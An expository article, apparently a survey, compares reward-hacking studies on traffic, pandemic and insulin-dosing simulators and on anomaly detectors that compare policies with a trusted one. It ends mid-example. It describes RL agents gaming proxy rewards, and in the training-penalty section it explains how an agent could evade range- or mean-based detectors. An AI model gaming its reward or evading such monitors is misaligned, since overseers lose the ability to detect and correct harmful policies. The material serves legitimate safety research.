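# Comparing reward-hacking mitigations on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators

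## The three simulators and their proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state of the environment. Here the policy is usually a neural network.

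The quantity that training pushes up is the reward over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less. Let $r_t$ be the number that a reward function $R$ assigns to the agent's state and action at step $t$, counting from 0. The return of a policy $\pi$ under $R$ is then

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the runs that the policy produces and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor in front only rescales the sum to the size of a single step's reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting on these simulators, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as one now.

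That formula reflects what the designer wants only through $R$. A designer who wants smooth traffic or a healthy patient has to express that goal as a reward function, which usually simplifies it. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the imperfect score that the agent maximizes in training. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that scores badly on the true reward. People can rarely write down the true reward outside a simulator, but in a simulator researchers can write both rewards, hide the true one from the agent, and later use it to score the agent's behaviour.

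*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway where the agent drives a car on an on-ramp and simulated humans drive the cars around it. The designer wants short journeys for everybody and uses average speed as a proxy. Small neural networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learn to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there, so that it doesn't slow the highway traffic.

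A car that stops on the ramp never gets its passenger to their destination, but it can raise the proxy reward by keeping the average speed higher. As an invented example, suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and a merging car slows everyone, itself included, to 27. The average speed is 27 if the car merges and about 28.6 if it stops, since twenty cars then travel at 30 and one at 0.

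Pan and colleagues built such cases to study when reward hacking appears. Others then used the simulators to test remedies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) penalized policies for straying from an acceptable existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrected the proxy using judgments about which of two runs is better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trained policies to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the proxy. The environments in these papers match in most respects, but not all.

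### Highway traffic

The traffic environment runs on Flow, a research extension of the widely used traffic simulator SUMO. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls a small fleet of autonomous cars. It observes the position and speed of each car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets each car's acceleration. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, an observation is a list of 50 numbers, an action is a list of 10, and a run lasts 300 steps.

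Descriptions of the traffic rewards often shorten them to "average speed" and "commute time", but each has three terms. According to Liu and colleagues, the proxy combines speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commute time and keeps the other two terms and their weights. The misspecification is therefore only in the speed term, which most people would accept at first sight because faster traffic does mean shorter journeys under ordinary driving. The hack is to stop a car on the ramp, and Laidlaw and colleagues add that this traps the cars behind it, so commute times there grow without limit for as long as the simulation runs.

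### A COVID-19 epidemic

PandemicSimulator, which Varun Kompella and colleagues built in 2020, simulates infections in a population with an SEIR model, in which people move through four conditions: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The make-up of the population and the infection dynamics are based on data from Austin, Texas. The agent plays the policymaker and sees test results but not the true number of infections. Restrictions have five stages, and the agent can tighten them by one stage, loosen them by one, or leave them unchanged. The observation has 312 numbers, and a run lasts 192 steps.

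The proxy that later papers use has three terms: infections (weight 10), a preference for lower stages of restriction (weight 0.1), and a preference for smooth changes between stages (weight 0.01). The true reward adds a fourth term, political cost, also with weight 10. The terms have different scales, so the weights alone don't determine how much each one matters. Still, political cost has the same weight as infections, so this is a large omission.

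An agent that is not penalised for political cost imposes restrictions that the public can see no reason for. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, before intensive care units showed any strain. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The policy was good for health and the economy, but closing things down without visible infection may set off unrest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a cruder policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. Both policies lack a visible justification, but they differ in how heavy the restrictions are over a whole run, so "the pandemic hack" may not be quite the same behaviour in every paper.

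### Insulin dosing, and a reversal of its rewards

The third environment, SimGlucose, simulates patients with type 1 diabetes and extends a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor whose readings are noisy. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses (48 of each) and decides how much insulin to give. A run of 5,760 steps covers 20 simulated days.

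What counts as hacking in the glucose simulator depends on the paper. In the original version, by Pan and colleagues, it means making the patient safer at too high a price. They trained the agent on a medical index of glycemic risk, which reflects the patient's chance of an acute episode of low blood sugar. Their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits and insulin, because they reasoned that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. Larger networks lowered the risk further but gave more insulin. An emergency visit was priced at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for roughly 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall.

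Laidlaw and colleagues reverse these roles, with a proxy that prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin and a true reward that is a standard measure of the patient's health risk. The hacking policy spends less on treatment and lets blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Later papers assign the rewards the same way. Liu and colleagues use expected patient cost as the only proxy term and blood-glucose risk as the only term in the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a proxy that covers the cost of insulin and hospital visits, with health risk as the true reward.

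The swap is easy to miss. Laidlaw and colleagues present the glucose task as an example of reward hacking that Pan and colleagues had already studied, and their description does not mention the change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they use the same environments and configurations as both earlier papers, but this cannot be right for the glucose rewards, which differ between the two. The original paper is also inconsistent. Its overview table gives the glucose objective as minimizing health risk, but the next cell ("risk in place of cost") and the discussion of results both make cost the true reward.

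The later version is easier to defend as an example of reward hacking, since most people would say that insulin treatment is for health and that cost is the convenient thing to measure. But it is a different experiment, so Pan and colleagues' findings about their glucose proxy are not direct evidence about the cost proxy that replaced it, and scores from the two versions should not be compared.

### From nine proxies to three

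The original study, by Pan and colleagues, was broader than its successors, with nine proxies in four environments. The fourth environment was Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. The study sorted the proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative weights. An "ontological" proxy captures the intended concept with a different quantity, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion into side streets.

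For each proxy, the authors trained networks with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude and measured both the proxy and true rewards. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as network size increased. In four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at some network size, which the authors call a phase transition.

| Environment | Proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
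|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty on health cost | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
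| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The stopped car is one of the sudden changes. The smaller networks merge a little clumsily, but their behaviour gives no sign that a larger network would never merge. The lane-change proxy is used on a second road layout, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one.

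The problem mostly did not appear in Riverraid. One of its proxies rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Bigger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the true score rose along with the proxy. Some agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs, which let them survive without shooting.

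A "no" in the table applies only to network size. Pan and colleagues also strengthened agents in other ways. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing in the pandemic simulator, which gives the agent a better view of the infections, had a similar but smaller effect.

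Later work on remedies dropped Riverraid and mostly kept one proxy for each of the other three simulators. These were speed in place of commute time for traffic, a reward that leaves out political cost for the pandemic, and the reversed form of the glucose proxy. Dropping Riverraid makes sense, because a method for preventing reward hacking can only be tested where hacking occurs. Leaving out the lane-change proxy and the proxy with the wrong scope is a greater loss, because both had lowered the true reward. The three proxies that became standard are all of the ontological type. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also try other proxies in supplementary experiments, and Pan and colleagues' own benchmark for detecting hacking policies uses five of the traffic and COVID-19 proxies.

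Laidlaw and colleagues added a small grid world, in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language-model task with a weak and a strong reward model. The grid world comes from Jan Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list it among the 2022 study's environments.

### The set-up that later papers share

Pan and colleagues asked how hacking changes as agents grow stronger. The later papers hold the size of the network fixed and compare training methods. These comparisons need a reference policy, which the main 2022 experiments did not use. This is an acceptable existing policy that a method starts from or stays close to. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy, and they count a result as reward hacking if it does worse than this policy, so a weak reference policy makes the test easier to pass.

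The reference policies come from behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a network on recorded demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without using any reward. For traffic, the demonstrator is the Intelligent Driver Model, which also moves the surrounding cars, so the reference policy makes the autonomous cars drive like the others. For glucose, it is a PID controller, a standard controller that sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. For the pandemic, it is a mixture of strategies that governments used and strategies that researchers wrote by hand.

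| Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward | What the hacking policy does | What the reference policy imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed, with acceleration and headway terms | Commute time, with the same two terms | Stops on the on-ramp so that highway traffic need not slow down | A standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Infections, level of restriction, smoothness of changes | The same, plus political cost | Restricts the population when few infections are visible | Real and hand-written lockdown strategies |
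| Glucose | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk from blood glucose | Saves money and lets glucose leave the healthy range | A standard insulin controller |

These reference policies vary in quality between papers, and a method that stays close to its reference policy will look worse when that policy is poor. Liu and colleagues reuse the trained networks that Laidlaw and colleagues released, so those two papers can share a baseline. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their traffic and glucose reference policies imitate only a handful of demonstrations, and they present their method for cases where no high-performing reference policy exists.

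On all three simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues started training from the reference policy instead of a random network, as is usual when training language models from human feedback. They also adjusted the training settings until an agent with no safeguard reliably hacked the proxy. This is reasonable, since otherwise a safeguard could appear to work only because the optimizer was too weak to find the hack. The experiments therefore measure how well a safeguard works when hacking is otherwise certain, not how often agents would hack these proxies under ordinary settings.

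During training, the agent receives the proxy reward or a version of it modified by the method under test. With a few exceptions, the papers use the true reward only to score the finished policy. Both Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also train a policy directly on the true reward to show how much a perfect specification would have gained. Laidlaw and colleagues also try several strengths for each of their penalties and report the one with the best true reward. This affects the comparison, because nobody could make that choice in practice without knowing the true reward.

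The third exception is part of the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which repairs the proxy using preferences between pairs of complete runs. Collecting enough preferences from human experts would have cost too much, so they simulated them by drawing each preference at random, with the run that has the higher true return more likely to be preferred. The method does not use the true reward's numerical values, but it does use information derived from them, unlike a method that works only from the proxy and the reference policy.

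## Detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one

A designer who can't fix the proxy reward can still try to recognise a hacking policy after training and refuse to use it. Pan and colleagues saw a particular need for this because the sudden changes they had found in larger networks came without warning. In a real city or epidemic, the true reward may also be observable only occasionally, or not at all, so their detection task, Polynomaly, requires a detector to classify a trained policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The detector is instead given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though it is not the best possible.

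### The task and its labels

Polynomaly covers traffic and the pandemic but not glucose. Its policies are trained networks of many sizes, and each one's true reward is averaged over 5 runs in traffic or 32 in the pandemic. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones, which makes it easier than real use, where borderline policies must also be classified. The remaining 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, are divided among five subtasks with one proxy each.

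The labels depend only on the true reward, so a policy that drives badly because its training went wrong gets the same label as one that exploits the proxy. This matters most for the proxy with too small a penalty on acceleration. In the network-size experiments, the true reward did not fall with that proxy, yet 7 of the 10 Polynomaly policies trained on it are labeled problematic. Some of those seven may have trained poorly rather than exploited the proxy.

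The trusted policy in each subtask is a small or medium-sized network, because the smaller networks reached a reasonable true reward without hacking. The trusted network has one hidden layer of 4 units for the proxy that replaces commute time with speed, and two hidden layers of 96 units each for the acceleration proxy.

### From two policies to one score

The detector first runs the unknown policy 5 times for 270 steps in traffic, or 32 times for 200 steps in the pandemic. At every tenth step in traffic and every step in the pandemic, it records the unknown policy's action distribution $P$, the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions in the current state. It then feeds the same state to the trusted policy, which never controls the simulator here, and records that policy's action distribution $Q$. This makes 135 comparisons for a traffic policy and 6,400 for a pandemic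 policy.

Next, the detector turns each comparison into a distance. One option is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which builds on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes infinite if $P$ gives some probability to an action that $Q$ rules out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

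$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The other option is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

In traffic, where the action is a continuous acceleration, integrals replace the sums. The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to $\log 2$, about 0.69, and this version of the Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1. Most textbooks call this formula the squared Hellinger distance and take its square root to get the distance. Taking the root doesn't change which of two individual distances is larger, but it can change which of two averages is larger, so anyone who reproduces the scores should check which version the code uses.

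In an invented example for one day of the epidemic, the trusted policy gives probability 0.1 to tightening restrictions, 0.8 to leaving them alone and 0.1 to loosening them. The unknown policy gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is 0.31, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33.

The last step reduces these distances to one anomaly score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The two scores can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted one by 0.33 on 10 days out of 200 and matches it exactly on the others, while another differs by 0.05 every day. The first policy has a mean of 0.017 and a range of 0.33, and the second has a mean of 0.05 and a range of 0. A detector that uses the mean therefore ranks the second policy as more suspicious, while one that uses the range ranks the first as more suspicious.

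The detector has to run the policy that might be dangerous. This is harmless in a simulator, but to check a policy meant for a real road or patient, the designer would need a simulator good enough for the hack to show up in it.

### Scores on 74 policies

The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy in which the problematic policy has the higher anomaly score. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50% on average.

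The table gives the AUROC for the three detectors whose scores Pan and colleagues list. For comparison, the last column gives the standard deviation of the AUROC for a detector that ranks the policies at random. With $m$ problematic and $n$ acceptable policies, this is $\sqrt{(m+n+1)/(12mn)}$.

| Subtask | Problematic / acceptable | Pairs | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | Spread of guessing |
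|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge: too small a penalty on acceleration | 7 / 3 | 21 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 20.9 points |
| Traffic merge: speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 63 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 15.0 points |
| Traffic merge: speed in place of commute time | 7 / 16 | 112 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 13.4 points |
| Traffic bottleneck: too small a penalty on lane changes | 9 / 3 | 27 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 20.0 points |
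| Pandemic: political cost left out | 6 / 7 | 42 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 16.7 points |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one subtask. Mean Jensen-Shannon does well on three traffic proxies that the main later experiments dropped, but no better than guessing on the two subtasks they kept. Range Hellinger does best on those two, with 71.4% for speed and 88.1% for the pandemic. A plausible explanation for the pandemic result is that the hacking policy tightens restrictions early, which takes only a few of the 200 decisions, so a mean would dilute the difference and a range would not. Nobody has tested this explanation.

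The pandemic percentages are less precise than they look. The 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies form only 42 pairs, so a single pair moves the AUROC by 2.4 points. The 45.2% corresponds to 19 of the 42 pairs, and the 88.1% to 37. The pairs are also not independent, because each policy appears in several of them. Moving one problematic policy from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change 7 pairs and raise the AUROC by 16.7 points.

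One acceptable policy seems to account for all five of range Hellinger's errors, judging by the F-1 score that Pan and colleagues also report. This score is $2c/(2c+f+m)$, where $c$ is the number of problematic policies caught, $f$ the number of false alarms and $m$ the number missed, at the threshold that maximizes the score. Range Hellinger's best F-1 on the pandemic is 0.923, or 12/13. With six problematic policies, that score requires catching all six with one false alarm. So, barring ties, one acceptable policy outranked five of the six problematic ones and every other pair was in the right order. Without that policy, the AUROC would have been 100%.

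A detector that ranked these 13 policies at random would score 88.1% or higher about 1.1% of the time, so for a detector chosen in advance this score would be decent evidence that it does better than chance. The mean Jensen-Shannon score of 45.2% is well within the range expected from random ranking, so it does not show that the detector is worse than chance.

Range Hellinger was singled out only after the results were known, because it scored best of the three on that subtask. The best of three useless, independent detectors ranking the same 13 policies would average about 64%. The real detectors make similar comparisons of the same policies, so their errors probably overlap, and picking the best should inflate the score less, though still somewhat. Averaged over the five subtasks, the three detectors differ little, scoring 68.5%, 71.9% and 73.4%. Picking the best detector for each subtask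 raises the average to 80.8%, but that requires already knowing the labels, and so the true reward. Pan and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that better detectors are possible, but it gives little help to someone with a new proxy who has to choose between a mean and a range.

The F-1 scores are even easier to misread. On the acceleration proxy, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies would. Range Hellinger also only matches this flag-everything strategy on the lane-change proxy (0.857) and on the proxy that measures speed near the merge (0.720). Two of the F-1 scores for the speed proxy, 0.646 and 0.842, do not correspond to any threshold on a set with seven problematic policies. The AUROC figures all match whole numbers of pairs and are the ones to rely on.

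### What a distance between actions can miss

These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a policy can differ from it by being better. In the speed subtask, the trusted policy is a network with 4 hidden units, and a larger network that merges more smoothly would also choose different accelerations. These detectors can't distinguish such an improvement from a hack, and the 16 acceptable policies in that subtask create many opportunities for false alarms.

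It can also miss a hack, because a small change in the actions can have a large effect. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), an early version of *Correlated Proxies*, gives the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. Suppose, for illustration, that the trusted policy never swerves towards the edge and the unknown policy swerves with probability 0.01 at each step. The Hellinger distance between their actions is only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but over 270 steps the unknown policy goes over the cliff in 93% of runs. Taking the range instead of the mean doesn't help, because the distance is equally small at every step before the fall.

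Another problem is that the detector evaluates the trusted policy in states the unknown policy reaches, which the trusted policy might never have reached itself. A network that always merges has had little or no training on what to do when stopped on the ramp with a long queue behind it. Its action distribution there may be close to arbitrary and could resemble the hacking policy's by chance. The distance then reflects how the trusted network behaves in unfamiliar states rather than what a sensible driver would do.

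### Occupancy distance as a detector

In the cliff example, the obvious sign of trouble is where the car ends up. A detector could therefore compare occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each state or state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the early version of their paper to explain why penalizing one kind of distance worked better than penalizing the other. They did not present the result as a new detector.

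They divided each training run into ten segments. For each segment, they recorded two KL divergences from the reference policy, one between action distributions and one between occupancy measures. They estimated the second with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They counted a segment as reward hacking if the agent had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy, and computed how well each divergence identified the hacking segments.

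| Environment | AUROC, action distance | AUROC, occupancy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | 89% | 100% |
| Traffic | 98% | 100% |
| Glucose | 79% | 99% |
| Pandemic | 82% | 94% |

Occupancy distance scores highest in every environment, by 20 points on glucose and by 2 on traffic. The traffic figure is surprising next to Polynomaly, where distances between actions scored between 52.7% and 71.4% on the same kind of proxy. But the two tests share little beyond the simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference policy that imitates a model of human driving, a different distance, and segments of their own training runs in place of Polynomaly's policies. Their definition of hacking also requires a high proxy reward, so a policy that only drives badly does not count. Their agents also hacked blatantly, and without a penalty, the loss on the true reward in traffic was about 25 times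 that of the reference policy.

The training runs may also have made the test easier, because many of them penalized one of the distances being tested. A strong penalty keeps the distance small and usually prevents hacking, while a very weak one allows both a large distance and hacking, so the design alone produces some association between the two. This could help either distance, but perhaps not equally, because two of the three kinds of penalty acted on occupancy and only one on actions. The gap on glucose is large enough that the advantage of occupancy is probably real. Still, scores of 99% and 100% are a poor guide to how the detector would do on policies from another group's training runs, and no one seems to have tried it on Polynomaly's policies.

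### Using a detector during training

Pan and colleagues also suggest adding the detector to the training objective. The agent would then maximize the proxy reward minus some multiple of its anomaly score, so hacking would reduce its reward. They say such a detector must be adversarially robust, meaning it must keep working when something is searching for its mistakes.

Polynomaly doesn't test what happens when the detector's score is part of the training objective. Its policies were trained on the proxy alone, so nothing in their training favoured evading a detector. When the score is part of the objective, training favours any change that raises the proxy reward without raising the score, including any hack the detector misses.

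Range Hellinger, the best detector on the pandemic subtask, has an obvious gap that an agent could exploit if the detector were used as a training penalty. A policy that departs from the trusted one by the same amount at every step has a range of zero, however large the departure, so an agent could lower its penalty by making its departures more uniform without making them smaller. If the penalty used the mean instead, an agent could take a few extreme actions and keep the mean low by copying the trusted policy the rest of the time. The occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues also uses a detector in training, but they keep retraining the discriminator as the agent changes, so the agent isn't optimizing against a fixed detector.

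One could instead keep a second detector out of training and use it only as a check, but even this may not be safe. Aether Research's *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments with two detectors of deception in language models. The monitor is a second language model that looks for signs of deception, and the probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Training against the monitor sometimes made the probe worse, and the reverse also happened. Two detectors of the traffic agent that rely on the same action distributions seem, if anything, more likely to fail together.

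### Detectors since Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues released Polynomaly's data in 2022, but the only published scores on it appear to be those of the three original baselines. It is therefore unknown whether a method from 2025 or 2026 would do better on these 74 policies. Several newer detectors address weaknesses of the baselines, but they were tested on language models.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the most similar method. It compares a language model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, which serves as the trusted policy. The comparison uses a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a set of numbers meant to keep only what matters for human preferences. Hacked responses appear as outliers among these compressed responses. The detector measures how far out they lie with the Mahalanobis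 distance, which is the distance from the centre of a cloud of points, adjusted for the cloud's spread in each direction. A shift that would be ordinary in one direction can therefore count as extreme in another. This helps separate differences that matter from those that don't, which a plain distance between action distributions cannot do. The paper also uses the distance as a training penalty, so the distance needs to be robust too.

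A distance measures how far a policy has moved but not in what direction. *IR³* (2026) addresses this by comparing a trained language model with its starting point and reconstructing a reward function that would explain the change, which people can then inspect for signs of hacking. To check the reconstruction, the researchers trained models on five known reward models and compared each recovered reward with the real one, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. For the traffic agent, a method like this might recover a reward for keeping the highway fast with no term for the cars on the ramp, which would be much more informative to the designer than an anomaly score of 0.3.

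Another gap is that Polynomaly only tests detectors on finished policies, although Pan and colleagues wanted to detect when the true reward starts to drop. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors on timing, in training where the reward comes from scoring answers against written criteria. Each detector is given the prompts, the model's answers, the criteria and, in most cases, the overall proxy score, and has to name the training step at which hacking began. General-purpose coding agents often detected the hacking but dated it badly, sometimes reacting too early to superficial signs and sometimes reacting only after the shortcut had taken over. Two simpler monitors, which followed a fixed procedure of step-by-step reasoning, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving them the proxy score did not make their dating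 more accurate in the runs where they did raise one. Six runs is an even smaller sample than the pandemic subtask's 13 policies, and one more detection would have raised the monitors' detection rate from half to two thirds.

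## Defining reward hacking by a correlation that breaks down

Polynomaly's labels came from one author's judgment of which true rewards were too low. Proving that a training method prevents reward hacking requires a definition that doesn't rest on such a judgment. Reward hacking is usually described as a high proxy reward with a bad true reward, which is too vague for such a proof. Laidlaw and colleagues identify two gaps in this description.

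It is unclear which rewards count as proxies. If a designer rewarded an agent for the exact opposite of what they wanted, training would lower the true reward, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the goal. It is also unclear how far the true reward has to fall. A language model trained on a learned reward is clearly hacking it if the model ends up writing nonsense, but the case is less clear if its answers are mediocre. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw says that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it, but that the lack of a formal definition has held back better remedies.

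### Two tests that are too strict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. The pair $R_1, R_2$ is hackable if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J(\pi, R_1) < J(\pi', R_1) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R_2) > J(\pi', R_2)$$

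If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

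If the robot can also act at random, even the attic-and-bedroom proxy fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always has a lower proxy return, 0.4, but a higher true return, 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if both rewards rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. A stochastic policy can change its behaviour slightly in any direction, so unless the two returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when the set includes only policies with nearly the highest proxy return. Useful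 unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, but a network that outputs action probabilities isn't limited to a finite set.

Laidlaw and colleagues are right to reject unhackability as a test for reasonable proxies, since in practice only a rescaled copy of the true reward would pass. Skalse and colleagues, however, had asked a different question: whether optimizing a proxy could ever make things worse. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric, so a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward makes the pair of rewards hackable just as the reverse does, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

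Another test, from research on robust decision-making, puts a fixed limit $c$ on the gap between the two rewards in every state and action. A policy's proxy and true returns could then differ by at most $c$, so a policy with a higher proxy return than the reference policy could have a true return at most $2c$ lower. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that real proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. When a car blocks the ramp, commute times behind it keep growing while the average speed stays high, so any $c$ large enough to cover the gap would be too large to be useful. The gap also depends on units, since changing metres per second to kilometres per hour alters it without changing which policy is best.

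### The definition

Laidlaw and colleagues fill both gaps with the reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. They argue that a designer who writes a proxy has some range of ordinary behaviour in mind and chooses a score that tracks the goal within it. Among human drivers, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. If the reward is learned from data, the ordinary behaviour is whatever produced the data.

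The formal version uses the occupancy measure, with later steps discounted just as later rewards are in the return:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The resulting shares add up to 1, and the return $J(\pi, R)$ is the average of $R$ weighted by them.

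A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. In words, take a random state-action pair from the reference policy's behaviour, work out how many standard deviations each reward is above or below its average, and multiply the two numbers. The average of this product is $r$, the ordinary Pearson correlation.

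Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

The proxy is hackable if this happens for a policy that maximizes the proxy return. A designer whose trained policy falls below the threshold would have done better to keep the reference policy.

The correlation requirement is weak because any $r$ above zero is enough, and learned rewards can meet it easily. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

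The phrase "optimized for" is somewhat ambiguous. A failed training run, with lower proxy and true rewards than the reference policy, would satisfy the inequality without exploiting anything. When the same group tested occupancy distance as a detector, they also required a higher proxy reward, which excludes such runs.

### An example with five state-action pairs

The numbers in this table are invented. Under the reference policy, the car spends equal time in four ordinary situations and never parks on the ramp.

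| State and action | Share, reference policy | Share, optimized policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking in a queue | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merging into heavy traffic | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Waiting on the ramp for a gap | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Driving on a clear road | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Staying parked on the ramp | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | −10 |

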